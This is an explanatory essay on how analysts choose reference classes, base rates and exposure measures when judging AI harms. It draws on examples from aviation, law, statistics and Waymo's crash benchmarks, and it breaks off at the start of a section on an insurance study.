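# Choosing reference classes when judging how dangerous an AI harm is

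## What does it mean to compare an AI harm with a familiar danger?

In risk analysis, a reference class is the set of cases an analyst groups with a new case to estimate how likely or serious an outcome is. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on forecasts of AI catastrophe, gives the example of car insurance. An insurer estimates a customer's accident risk from past accidents among drivers in the same city, and narrows the group by age or type of car when it has that information. Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on such groupings because many of the systems are new and have short records. People compare driverless cars with human drivers, chatbots with medicines or social media, and possible future systems with the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species. Two people who agree on the number of deaths and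 injuries can still reach opposite conclusions about the danger if they compare that number with different things.

### Base rates and the outside view

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a reference class. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls an embarrassing experience that taught him the value of base rates. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, each member privately estimated how long the draft textbook would take to finish. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how long other teams had taken from the same stage. Fox realised that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He also rated the present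 team slightly below average. The book took eight more years to finish and was never used.

The team had estimated from the details of its own case, such as the number of chapters planned and the time the first two had taken. Kahneman and Amos Tversky later named this approach the inside view. Fox's answer gave the outside view, an estimate from the record of similar cases. Fox had known about the other teams all along and had still guessed about two years, like everyone else. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* describes a general tendency of decision makers to treat their problem as unique and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios.

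Kahneman's advice is to start from the base rate and then adjust for what is particular to the case. Someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should start with the city's average for women, then guess higher if they learn that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team. Kahneman doesn't treat the curriculum story as proof, because the close match between forecast and outcome was "surely a fluke". He also says the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer only "if the reference class is properly chosen", and most disputes about AI harms are about whether it has been.

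Some AI risk analysts already use base rates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a scenario where nobody uses a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), based on historic frequencies, case studies and expert review. The analyst then estimates the risk in the same scenario with the model in use. The difference is the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds. The procedure has to change for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because those have no AI-free version to start from.

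### Comparators and exposure

Comparing harms requires a comparator and a measure of exposure. The comparator is the particular population, product or practice used as the baseline for the AI system's harm. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, users, hours or conversations, and is the denominator of a harm rate.

The familiar comparison between flying and driving can go wrong in both its units and its choice of comparator. In *Is it safer to fly or drive?*, Evans, Frick and Schwing examined the most widely quoted death rates for American travel, 0.6 per billion miles by air and 24 by road. The air figure counts passenger deaths per passenger mile, while the road figure counts all deaths per vehicle mile. The road figure also covers the average road, whereas a traveller who might otherwise fly would drive on rural interstate highways, and the risk varies widely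 with the driver and the vehicle. These problems don't show that driving is safer than flying, but they do mean that the fortyfold gap between 0.6 and 24 should not be read as the extra danger a particular traveller would face by taking the car.

The choice of exposure measure can reverse a ranking as well as change the size of a gap. In an invented example, service A has 40 deaths a year among 200 million users, who spend 2 billion hours on it. Hazard B has 100 deaths a year among 100 million people, who spend 20 billion hours exposed to it. A's death rate is lower than B's per person but higher per hour.

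| Invented figures, per year | Service A | Hazard B | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 40 | 100 | A, by a factor of 2.5 |
| Deaths per million users | 0.2 | 1 | A, by a factor of 5 |
| Deaths per billion hours | 20 | 5 | B, by a factor of 4 |

All three rows are correct. The order reverses because the average user of A spends 10 hours a year with it, while the average person exposed to B spends 200. Deaths per person equal deaths per hour multiplied by hours per person. An hour with A is four times as deadly as an hour with B, but people spend twenty times as long with B, so B causes five times as many deaths per person.

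Which rate to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how much risk a typical user of A runs in a year, at present levels of use, needs the rate per user. Someone who wants to know what happens if A becomes a daily habit may need the rate per hour. Suppose its 200 million users came to spend 100 hours a year each. At the same hourly rate, A would then cause 400 deaths, or 2 per million users, twice the figure for B. That forecast holds only if the danger builds up hour by hour. If it comes instead from a single event, say the first time someone follows a piece of bad advice, the extra hours might add very little. (Neither rate shows how many of the 40 people would have died without the service, which is a separate problem.)

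Choosing a unit of exposure therefore means assuming something about where the danger comes from, and sometimes data can test the assumption. Barnett (2007), a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did this for aviation in *Measure for Measure*. Barnett found nine safety measures in recent use, some per mile, some per hour and some per departure. Of the 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights that ended in fatal accidents from 1987 through 2006, only one was at cruising altitude when the emergency arose. Miles and hours are poor measures of exposure here because the risk comes mainly from taking off and landing. A journey from Montreal to Vancouver with two stops is roughly three times as risky as the nonstop flight, though the distance is almost the same.

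The choice of numerator also matters. Barnett notes that between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents on US domestic jets more than doubled, while accidents that killed more than half the passengers fell by a factor of eight. Anyone who used total accidents to measure the risk of death would have thought the risk was rising when it was falling.

Whether coal mining seems to have become safer or more dangerous can depend on the choice of denominator. In *The Psychology of risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic cites earlier work by Crouch and Wilson showing that, between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee. A government that needs a certain amount of coal has reason to look at deaths per ton, while a union leader has reason to look at deaths per employee. Better data would not settle which measure to use, since the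 two parties want to know different things.

Some rankings stay the same under every reasonable choice of unit, and then the choice matters much less. Berezovski (2026), in *Comparative Risk Metrics for U.S. Commercial Aviation*, gives the risks of airline travel per passenger mile, per trip, per hour, per year and over a lifetime. Airlines were the safest mode of transport on every measure in the report, according to Travel Agent Central's *How Flying Measures Up Against Everyday Risks*.

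### Four jobs for a comparison

People compare an AI harm with a familiar danger for at least four purposes: to predict how likely the harm is, to rank it by size among other harms, to judge whether it is acceptable, and to suggest which rules should apply. A reference class that works well for one of these purposes can work badly for another.

Fox's set of earlier curriculum teams was a good reference class for forecasting, and it gave a 40 percent chance of failure. That figure was not enough to decide whether the project was worth the risk. Kahneman writes that nobody on the team would have willingly put six more years into a project with those odds, but that judgement came from what the members wanted from their working lives. A ministry with plenty of money and no other way to get a textbook might have gone ahead at the same odds.

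For ranking, interstate driving is a sensible comparison for a domestic flight, because a nervous flyer would probably drive instead. But it would be a bad reference class for predicting air accidents. Perkins reports in *Science News* that the risk of highway driving spreads almost evenly over the trip. An analyst who assumed the same of flying would predict that a 2,500-mile flight is about five times as dangerous as a 500-mile one, but Barnett's evidence indicates that the two are nearly equal in risk.

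One common way to judge whether a risk is acceptable is to compare it with one people already live with. European transport regulation does this through a principle called GAMAB, from its French initials, under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens this to the growing habit among AI organisations of judging a model by its marginal risk over a chosen baseline. An existing railway is a reasonable reference class for judging whether a new one is acceptable, but it is little use for ranking the new one among the other dangers in people's lives. The test limits the change in risk without measuring the total, so a line can pass by being only slightly safer than a terrible predecessor.

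Courts use yet another kind of resemblance when they extend legal rules to new cases. In 1932 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer owed a duty of reasonable care because the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair had caused a lift to collapse. The principle did not apply to a workman hurt by a defective crane, who had been able to inspect the crane and knew about its defects. The bottle and lift cases were alike because neither victim could check for the danger. They would not form a useful class for predicting accidents, since the frequency of snails in ginger beer is no guide to how often lifts fall.

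Arguments for regulating AI often have the same form as this one from *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*: AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good, governments regulate cigarettes, and so they should regulate AI. That argument doesn't depend on AI killing people at anything like the rate that smoking does, so showing that the death rates differ isn't enough to answer it. The choice of comparison still has consequences. The researcher Matthijs Maas examines them in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, Maas holds that none of the usual terms for AI is strictly right or wrong, but that the one policymakers adopt could determine the shape of the policy.

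The question "Is AI really like X?" is usually too vague to answer. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this point to David Manheim, who had written a post arguing that biological risks are a poor analogy for AI risks. Byrnes asked whether he and Manheim were more alike than different. They are nearly identical for the purposes of a conversation about cardiovascular physiology, but probably not for one about films. A difference between two things matters only if it undermines a particular point that someone is using the comparison to make. Manheim agreed that ideal reasoners would keep the similarities and differences separate, but replied that real people were failing to do so and were drawing bad conclusions. Byrnes seems right about the logic, and Manheim can also be right about how people argue in practice.

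### Reference classes and analogies

The snail and lift examples also show that a comparison can be useful without giving a number. A reference class gives a frequency, such as the share of teams that failed, while an analogy suggests a mechanism, or in law a reason, and can do so from a single case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the usual form of an argument from analogy. Two things are alike in some known respects, one has a further feature, and so the other plausibly has that feature or one like it. In 1934, for example, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds with a chemical structure similar to morphine's, hoping they would relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that the drug might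 share morphine's narcotic effects too, and tests on animals and then people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

Schaumann had no base rate. To get one, a chemist would have had to collect many compounds that resemble morphine and count how many relieve pain. The analogy gave him a reason to think that the structure the drug shared with morphine was acting on the body in the same way. That was enough to justify testing the drug, but not prescribing it untested.

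Analogies vary greatly in strength. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might harbour life because they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Despite these resemblances, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his argument as an example of minimal support. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion, but even if he was right, we can't tell from Reid's list how much it adds.

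An analogy can become a reference class if someone counts the cases. Writers on AI risk often liken a superhuman AI to a new intelligent species, which suggests how humans might come to harm. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) treats new intelligent species as a reference class and derives probabilities from it. Unlike the analogy, this requires decisions such as which species belong in the class and what has to happen to the others for a case to count as a disaster. Readers can challenge each decision, so the resulting probabilities are easier to dispute than the analogy, though not necessarily more accurate.

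### Cars, chatbots and catastrophe

How useful a reference class is depends on how closely the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* treats this as a spectrum, with coin tosses at one end. For car accidents, the essay suggests, estimates might vary by about 20 percent depending on the data chosen, which insurers can tolerate. Political upheavals are much further along the spectrum. Human extinction through AI is further still, and the essay argues that it has no usable reference class.

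Self-driving cars are among the easier cases, because there are records of miles driven and crashes for both the cars and human drivers. The comparison still depends on which drivers and which roads are counted. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so there is also the question of whether a self-driving car should have to be safer than the average driver or than a sober, attentive one.

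Even the count of harms linked to chatbots is hard to interpret, because we would need to know how many suicides and psychotic episodes would have occurred among the same people without chatbots. It is also unclear whether to measure exposure in users, hours or conversations, and whether a court or regulator looking for a rule to apply should treat a chatbot more like a consumer product, a medicine or a social network.

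It is unclear whether any past events are close enough to an AI catastrophe to supply a frequency, or whether they supply only analogies. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has argued that seemingly unique events still belong to classes. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, would have been unprecedented, but it could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting, and experts in the field still differ on the risk by roughly a factor of ten. If the precedents supply only analogies, a government that has to act before the evidence is in must also decide how much weight to give them.

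## What makes one reference class better than another?

A Greek exit from the euro fits several classes of past event, and there is no reason to expect them all to give the same frequency. Any single case belongs to many classes, the outcome occurs at different rates in them, and the statistics alone don't show which rate applies. The English logician John Venn discussed this difficulty in 1866, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named it the reference class problem.

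A criminal sentence in New York once depended on the choice of reference class. In December 1991, officers at John F. Kennedy Airport caught Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin, and the evidence showed at least seven earlier trips. The sentencing rules required an estimate of everything he had carried. The trial court first multiplied 427.7 by eight, which in effect put Shonubi in a class of one. After an appeal court rejected that for lack of "specific evidence", the trial court based its estimate on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between his first and last trips. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, asks why the class should not be toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, since that was Shonubi's day job. Nobody would choose that class, but explaining why requires a rule, and the rule would also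 have to cover more plausible candidates, such as all smugglers at the airport or Nigerian smugglers at every airport.

### Other meanings of probability

In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects more than frequentism, the theory that defines probability as how often something happens in a class. In his view, the main rival theories either face their own versions of the problem or avoid it only by giving up too much.

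On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible outcomes in which the event occurs. But it is hard to decide which outcomes are equally possible. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and nothing else is known about them. If all lengths are equally possible, the chance that a cube's side is at most half a metre is 1/2. If all face areas are equally possible, it is 1/4, and if all volumes are, it is 1/8. The probability depends on how we divide up the possibilities, just as it can depend on which reference class we choose.

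The logical interpretation treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. The probability then varies with the evidence, just as a frequency varies with the reference class. Even a theorist who uses all the available evidence needs a rule for how strongly it supports the hypothesis, and different rules give different probabilities.

Propensity theorists say that a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. If the set-up is repeatable, an analyst has to say what counts as repeating it. For example, repeating a car journey could mean keeping the same driver, the same road, or the same weather. Some versions of the theory avoid this choice by tying the tendency to the complete state of the world at the time, but that state never recurs, so nobody can measure the tendency through repeated trials.

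Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees of belief. If a person's beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, no reference class is needed. But then one person can put the chance of a disaster at 90 percent and another at 0.1 percent, and neither has made a mistake. If beliefs must also match known frequencies, we again have to choose which reference class to take those frequencies from.

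Hájek calls the accounts of probability that escape the reference class problem "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. He proposes treating conditional probability as basic. On this view, a user has no unconditional probability of coming to harm, only a probability given some condition, such as being an adult or an hour of use. He thinks this settles what probabilities are, but concedes that it doesn't settle which condition to use when making a decision. So a forecaster can't avoid choosing a reference class by saying that a number is only a personal degree of belief, at least if other people are meant to act on it.

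### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach's rule was to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". This is often good advice. A 40-year-old heavy smoker who wants to know his chance of living another 15 years should look at smokers his age before the whole population.

The rule fails when a case belongs to two narrow classes and neither contains the other. Franklin quotes an old example about Jones, who is both a Texan and a philosopher. Suppose that 99 percent of Texans and 1 percent of philosophers are millionaires, and that nobody has data on Texan philosophers. Franklin calls the problem of combining the two classes unsolved. The choice between them would hardly matter if the rates were close, but when they are this far apart, any blend of them is unreliable.

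Reichenbach also left open how much data makes statistics reliable. His rule needs a ban on pointless narrowing, since an analyst could always narrow a class of houses by adding the street number. Franklin therefore adds that analysts should not split a class by irrelevant attributes, and defines a relevant attribute as one correlated with the outcome.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon based his rule on relevance. He recommended the broadest class that is homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it would change the rate. An incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington shows the appeal of this rule. A white woman handed her coat check to a Black historian, who was a member, and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were, so race was correlated with being an attendant. But all the attendants wore uniforms, so nobody without a uniform was an attendant,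 whatever their race. Dividing the class of people without uniforms by race would not have changed the rate.

It is usually hard to confirm that a class is homogeneous, because an analyst has to test every attribute that might matter, and rare harms provide little data for those tests. Suppose a class has ten deaths, and an attribute that doubles the risk is present for half of the exposure. On average the deaths would split into about 3.3 and 6.7, a difference that chance alone often produces. The class could therefore look homogeneous only because it is too small to reveal the difference in risk. Also, if every death has a sufficient cause, an analyst who kept dividing classes until they were homogeneous would stop only when each had a rate of zero or one. In practice an analyst can divide only by the attributes already known to matter, so people who know different things will end up with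 different classes.

A more recent proposal comes from law, where each side has a motive to pick the class that favors it. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants the court to take her background rate from women under fifty with no family history of cancer, while the defendant wants to take it from smokers like her. If her risk after the spill was 6 in 10,000, a background rate of 2 in 10,000 would mean that the spill tripled her risk, but a rate of 4 in 10,000 would mean that it less than doubled her risk. Both classes are plausible, so common sense doesn't help a jury much in choosing between them.

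Cheng's answer is that choosing a class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. A class that is too narrow is like a curve that wiggles to pass through every data point. It fits the accidents of the sample and so predicts new cases badly. A class that is too broad is like a straight line drawn through points that plainly bend. Statisticians already have formulas for striking a balance, and the best known is the Akaike information criterion:

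AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and L is the highest probability the model can give to the observed data. A lower score is better, so an extra quantity has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for adding it.

For example, suppose two groups of users each spend 10 million hours with a service, and one group suffers 8 harms and the other 12. Splitting them into two classes means estimating two rates instead of one. Two rates fit better and lower the second term by about 0.8, but the extra rate adds 2 to the first term, so the criterion favours a single class. If the counts were 6 and 14, the better fit would lower the second term by about 3.3, and the criterion would favour two classes.

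The main limit, as Cheng acknowledges, is that nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything, so the method can only rank the classes that somebody has proposed. That may be enough for a court, which has to decide between two parties, but a public argument about AI has no set list of proposed classes. Franklin grants that the approach gives reasonable results but calls it "arguably not well grounded in theory". Other statistical methods produce much the same curves, and statisticians disagree about why any of them work.

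The criterion is also limited for new technologies, because it compares ways of grouping cases whose outcomes are already known. An analyst could use it to decide whether two groups of drivers should share one accident rate, but not whether a product with no record belongs with either group.

### One prediction or many

In 2025 the computer scientist Aaron Roth and the philosopher Alexander Tolbert argued that the reference class problem becomes easier when someone makes many predictions. A hospital might have two models that predict which patients will be readmitted. Both models' predictions match the readmission rate overall and in every group of patients the staff have thought to check. Yet the models often disagree about individual patients, so it might seem that the hospital has to choose between them arbitrarily.

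Roth and Tolbert turn the disagreement itself into a reference class. The hospital puts all the patients to whom the first model gives a clearly higher risk than the second into one group, and those to whom it gives a clearly lower risk into another. At least one of these groups must be fairly large. Suppose the first model predicts an average readmission rate of 30 percent for that group and the second predicts 10 percent. Whatever the true rate is, at least one model is wrong by 10 points or more. The hospital corrects that model for that group, which lowers the model's average squared error, and then looks for disagreements again. Because the error can't fall below zero, the process has to end, and by then the two models give similar risks for almost all patients.

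The amount of data needed is manageable. In Roth and Tolbert's example, the two models start with a squared error of at most 0.1 and end up within 5 percentage points of each other for 95 percent of patients. Getting there takes roughly 800 rounds and 34,000 records, regardless of how much information the hospital holds on each patient.

None of this settles the case of a particular patient, as Roth and Tolbert accept. The two models may still disagree about her, and even if they agree, she belongs to other groups with different rates. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) makes a related point about risk scores. A score is calibrated within a group if, for example, 10 percent of members scored at 10 percent go on to have the outcome. This doesn't show what the score means for each member, though many writers think it does, because each member also belongs to many other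 groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated in all of them.

Roth and Tolbert's method works for some judgements about AI harm but not others. A company that runs driverless cars makes predictions about millions of similar trips and soon learns how each one ended, so it can test two models that give different crash risks against each other. A company that tries to predict which chatbot conversations put a user in danger also has many cases, but the method works only if the company finds out what happened to the users afterwards, and often it won't.

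The rarity of serious harm is another obstacle. A tolerance of 5 percentage points is acceptable for hospital readmissions but useless for a harm that affects one user in 100,000, because a model that predicted no harm would count as agreeing with one that predicted harm to 4 percent of users. Under the formula behind the 34,000 figure, each halving of the tolerance multiplies the data required by about eleven.

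People usually argue about how dangerous a particular system is, which is much closer to a single case. A hundred million conversations with one chatbot are all observations of the same system. We can use them to estimate that system's rate of harm very well, but not to determine which other systems or products it belongs with, or how its successor will behave. A forecast of an AI catastrophe is entirely a single case, with no earlier outcomes to check and, critics say, far too many candidate classes.

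### How much to borrow from a broader class

Many systems fall between those extremes and have only a short record of their own. The analyst can use a narrow class, which may contain only the system itself, or a broader class of similar systems, but each choice brings a different kind of error.

A narrow class is relevant but gives a noisy estimate. Franklin gives the example of a surveillance video in which 18 of 20 cars ran a red light. The obvious estimate is 90 percent, but with so few cars the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 70 to 97 percent. More data reduces this error, but halving it takes four times as many cases. A broad class has less noise, but it mixes members with different rates, and more data will not fix that. A billion miles of driving by the general population would give a very precise figure for the average driver, but that figure could still mislead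 about one cautious driver.

Insurers have faced this trade-off for a long time, and their answer is to use both classes. They take a weighted average:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class rate

Z is the credibility weight, the share of the estimate that comes from the case's own data. It depends on the amount of exposure, n, and on a constant, k:

Z = n / (n + k)

An invented chatbot has 3 recorded harms in 20 million hours of use, or 0.15 per million hours. Similar services have averaged 0.50 per million. If k is 60 million hours, then Z is 20 / (20 + 60), or 0.25. The chatbot's own rate therefore gets a weight of 0.25 and the other services' average gets 0.75, so the estimate is 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.50, or about 0.41 per million hours.

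The result depends heavily on k, which is the random variation within a typical member of the class divided by the assumed variation between members. If the services are nearly identical, most of the gap between 0.15 and 0.50 is probably luck, so k should be large and the estimate should stay near the class rate. If they differ a lot, the chatbot's own record should get more weight. For rare, independent events, the random variation per million hours is about equal to the rate itself, here 0.50, so each value of k implies a particular spread in the services' true rates.

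| k, in million hours | Implied spread of true rates (standard deviation, per million hours) | Z | Estimate, per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 180 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Someone who chooses 60 million is therefore claiming that most of the services have true rates between about 0.4 and 0.6. The formula still requires this judgement but makes it explicit, so a critic can challenge it directly. In this example, a critic would have good reason to. At the class rate, 20 million hours should have produced 10 harms, but only 3 were recorded. Even with the spread that k = 60 million implies, the standard statistical model for such counts gives a member of the class only about a 2 percent chance of a record this good. The chatbot may have been lucky, or some harms may have gone unrecorded, but the services may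 also differ more than the analyst assumed, or this one may not belong among them.

The choice of class also matters less as a system builds up its own record. If k stays at 60 million and two analysts choose classes with rates of 0.10 and 2.0, their estimates after 20 million hours are 0.11 and 1.54, a fourteenfold difference. After 200 million hours at the same rate of harm, the estimates are 0.14 and 0.58. They still differ by a factor of four, but most of the original gap has closed, even though neither analyst has changed class.

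Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, considers how an insurer should price liability for Waymo, a driverless taxi company whose record is split unevenly between cities. The data cover 648 reported crashes over about 116 million miles in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026, an average of 5.59 crashes per million miles.

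| City | Million miles | Own crash rate | Credibility weight | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.62 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.37 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.72 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.29 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin has the worst record, but so few miles that the method puts it level with San Francisco and Los Angeles. The weights correspond to a k of about 56 million miles, which Jang calculated from the variation in the data instead of choosing it by judgement, though four cities are a small sample for estimating how much cities differ.

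Jang also tested the broad class by leaving out each city in turn and predicting it from the other three. Treating all the cities as one class did far worse than using models that let them differ, and its worst prediction was for Phoenix, by far the safest city. Jang then tried to improve on this by measuring how alike the cities are in roads, population and past crashes, so that predictions for a new city would rely most on the cities it resembles. This brought no detectable gain with four cities, but simulations suggested that detecting one reliably would take about twelve, so measuring similarity carefully may still be worthwhile.

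Jang argues that the approach makes the borrowing "auditable", because a regulator can ask which cities inform the rate for a new one and get a numerical answer. For a hypothetical service in Boston, the answer is mainly San Francisco, and the forecast is 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 to 8.28. A regulator might then ask why the central estimate is so far below the 6.98 recorded in San Francisco. It would be much harder to know what to ask about an unexplained expert judgement.

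### Working criteria

No rule determines the right class, but some reasons for choosing one are better than others. A class is good for prediction if its cases share a causal mechanism with the new case, and if the analyst counts the same outcome and measures exposure in a comparable way across them. It also contains enough data, and the analyst has chosen its cases without looking at their outcomes.

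The case for requiring a shared mechanism is strongest when the technology is new. Franklin's test of relevance requires only correlation, which is enough while new cases keep coming from the same process as the old ones. A car insurer can use a postcode without knowing why it predicts accidents. When the process may have changed, a correlation in the old data may not hold for the new cases, and a shared mechanism is the main reason to expect the old rate to carry over. Jang points out that each software release can change a driverless car's risk abruptly, whereas the population of human drivers changes slowly. Last year's driverless cars are a good reference class for this year's only if the causes of crashes have stayed much the same. However, it is easy to imagine a mechanism that isn't there, and Franklin recommends exposing beliefs about mechanisms to a committee of experts or to cross-examination.

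A good reference class counts the same outcome as the case being judged, and outcomes that sound similar can occur at very different rates. Jang cites an earlier study of Waymo's insurance record that found 11 liability claims in 25.3 million miles, or 0.43 per million. The rate of crash reports in Jang's own data is 5.59 per million miles, about thirteen times as high. The periods differ, but much of the gap must come from what is being counted, since a car can be in a reportable crash without anyone making a claim against its operator. Comparing one company's claims with another's crash reports would make the first company look much safer, even if it wasn't.

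Exposure measured in the same unit isn't always comparable, but the credibility formula treats every hour as equally informative. The invented chatbot's 20 million hours might be mostly short daytime questions about homework, while people use the other services for long conversations at night. Z would then be too high for predicting what happens when the chatbot's users start talking to it at night too. Jang similarly observes that downtown Phoenix is close to suburban Phoenix on the map but, for a driverless car, has more in common with downtown Austin.

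Whether a class has enough data depends on the number of harms as well as the amount of exposure. Three harms in 20 million hours are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.44 per million hours. With no harms in the same period, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15 per million hours, by the usual 95 percent standard. The need for enough data conflicts with the need for a shared mechanism, because requiring a close match usually leaves fewer cases. The credibility weight is a way to manage that conflict, and forecasters sometimes pool several classes for the same reason.

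Unless a class's membership is fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes, the class can be made to show almost anything. Hu shows that if a predictor sometimes makes mistakes, we can define a group that contains only the people it got wrong. The predictor fails completely in that group, however good it is overall. Roth and Tolbert's classes also single out problem areas, but they avoid this objection because the hospital forms them from the models' predictions and only then looks at who was readmitted. An analyst who builds a class of dangerous technologies from famous disasters has chosen its members by their outcomes, so the high rate of disaster in that class is very weak evidence about the next technology.

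## Which drivers should self-driving cars be compared with?

Driverless taxis meet those criteria better than most AI systems, partly because they share their streets with the human drivers they are compared with. Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for the human benchmark. Waymo had about 3 such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The counts include every crash, whoever was at fault. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately.

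The human benchmark varies far more from city to city than Waymo's own rate does.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower |
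| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |

Waymo's cars have more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, yet their percentage reduction relative to human drivers is larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high. Waymo's crash rate is below the benchmark in every city, but a mediocre system's might not be. A system with 3 injury crashes per million miles would have a crash rate about 50 percent above the Phoenix benchmark and less than half the San Francisco benchmark.

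### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers using police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways, where crashes are rarer per mile and its driverless cars have done little driving. Including freeway miles would make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where Waymo's cars drive. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, have calculated separate crash rates for freeways and surface streets in urban areas of four states, for use when driverless cars do more freeway driving.

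A county average still mixes busy downtowns with quiet suburbs, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of its own miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. If a robotaxi fleet does 70 percent of its driving downtown, the weighted human benchmark rises to 6.2, even though people drive no differently. This is fair because the fleet also faces the higher downtown risk. The weighting can't yet account for time of day, since the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more night driving than other cars, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

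The correction for unreported crashes is easier to dispute. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Correcting for this means dividing the police count by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. Without the correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The estimate is national, and Waymo accepts that reporting may differ between cities. But the result doesn't depend on the correction. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and those rates, 0.29 for Waymo and 1.61 for human drivers, also give a reduction of 82 percent.

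### Crashes, crashed vehicles and national averages

Crashes per mile and crashed vehicles per mile are easy to confuse in these comparisons because both are labelled as crash rates. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, and people drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

The second figure is the right one to compare with a robotaxi fleet's crash rate. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, each driver has had one crash in 100 miles, but dividing the one crash by their combined 200 miles gives half that rate. A fleet operator counts every crash that involves one of its cars and divides by its own miles. Comparing that rate with 1.9 makes the fleet look almost 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

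National averages also raise the problem of location. The engineer Missy Cummings, who has used the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA, has compared robotaxis with drivers nationwide. Waymo objects to such comparisons in general, arguing that crash rates vary too much between places for a national average to be a suitable benchmark.

Companies have also had to report much smaller crashes than those in the national figures, which cover only crashes that reached the police. A higher rate in the company reports therefore doesn't show that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers.

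### The Insurance Institute's study

The strongest outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for differences in reporting by removing the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, rather than by adjusting the human crash count.

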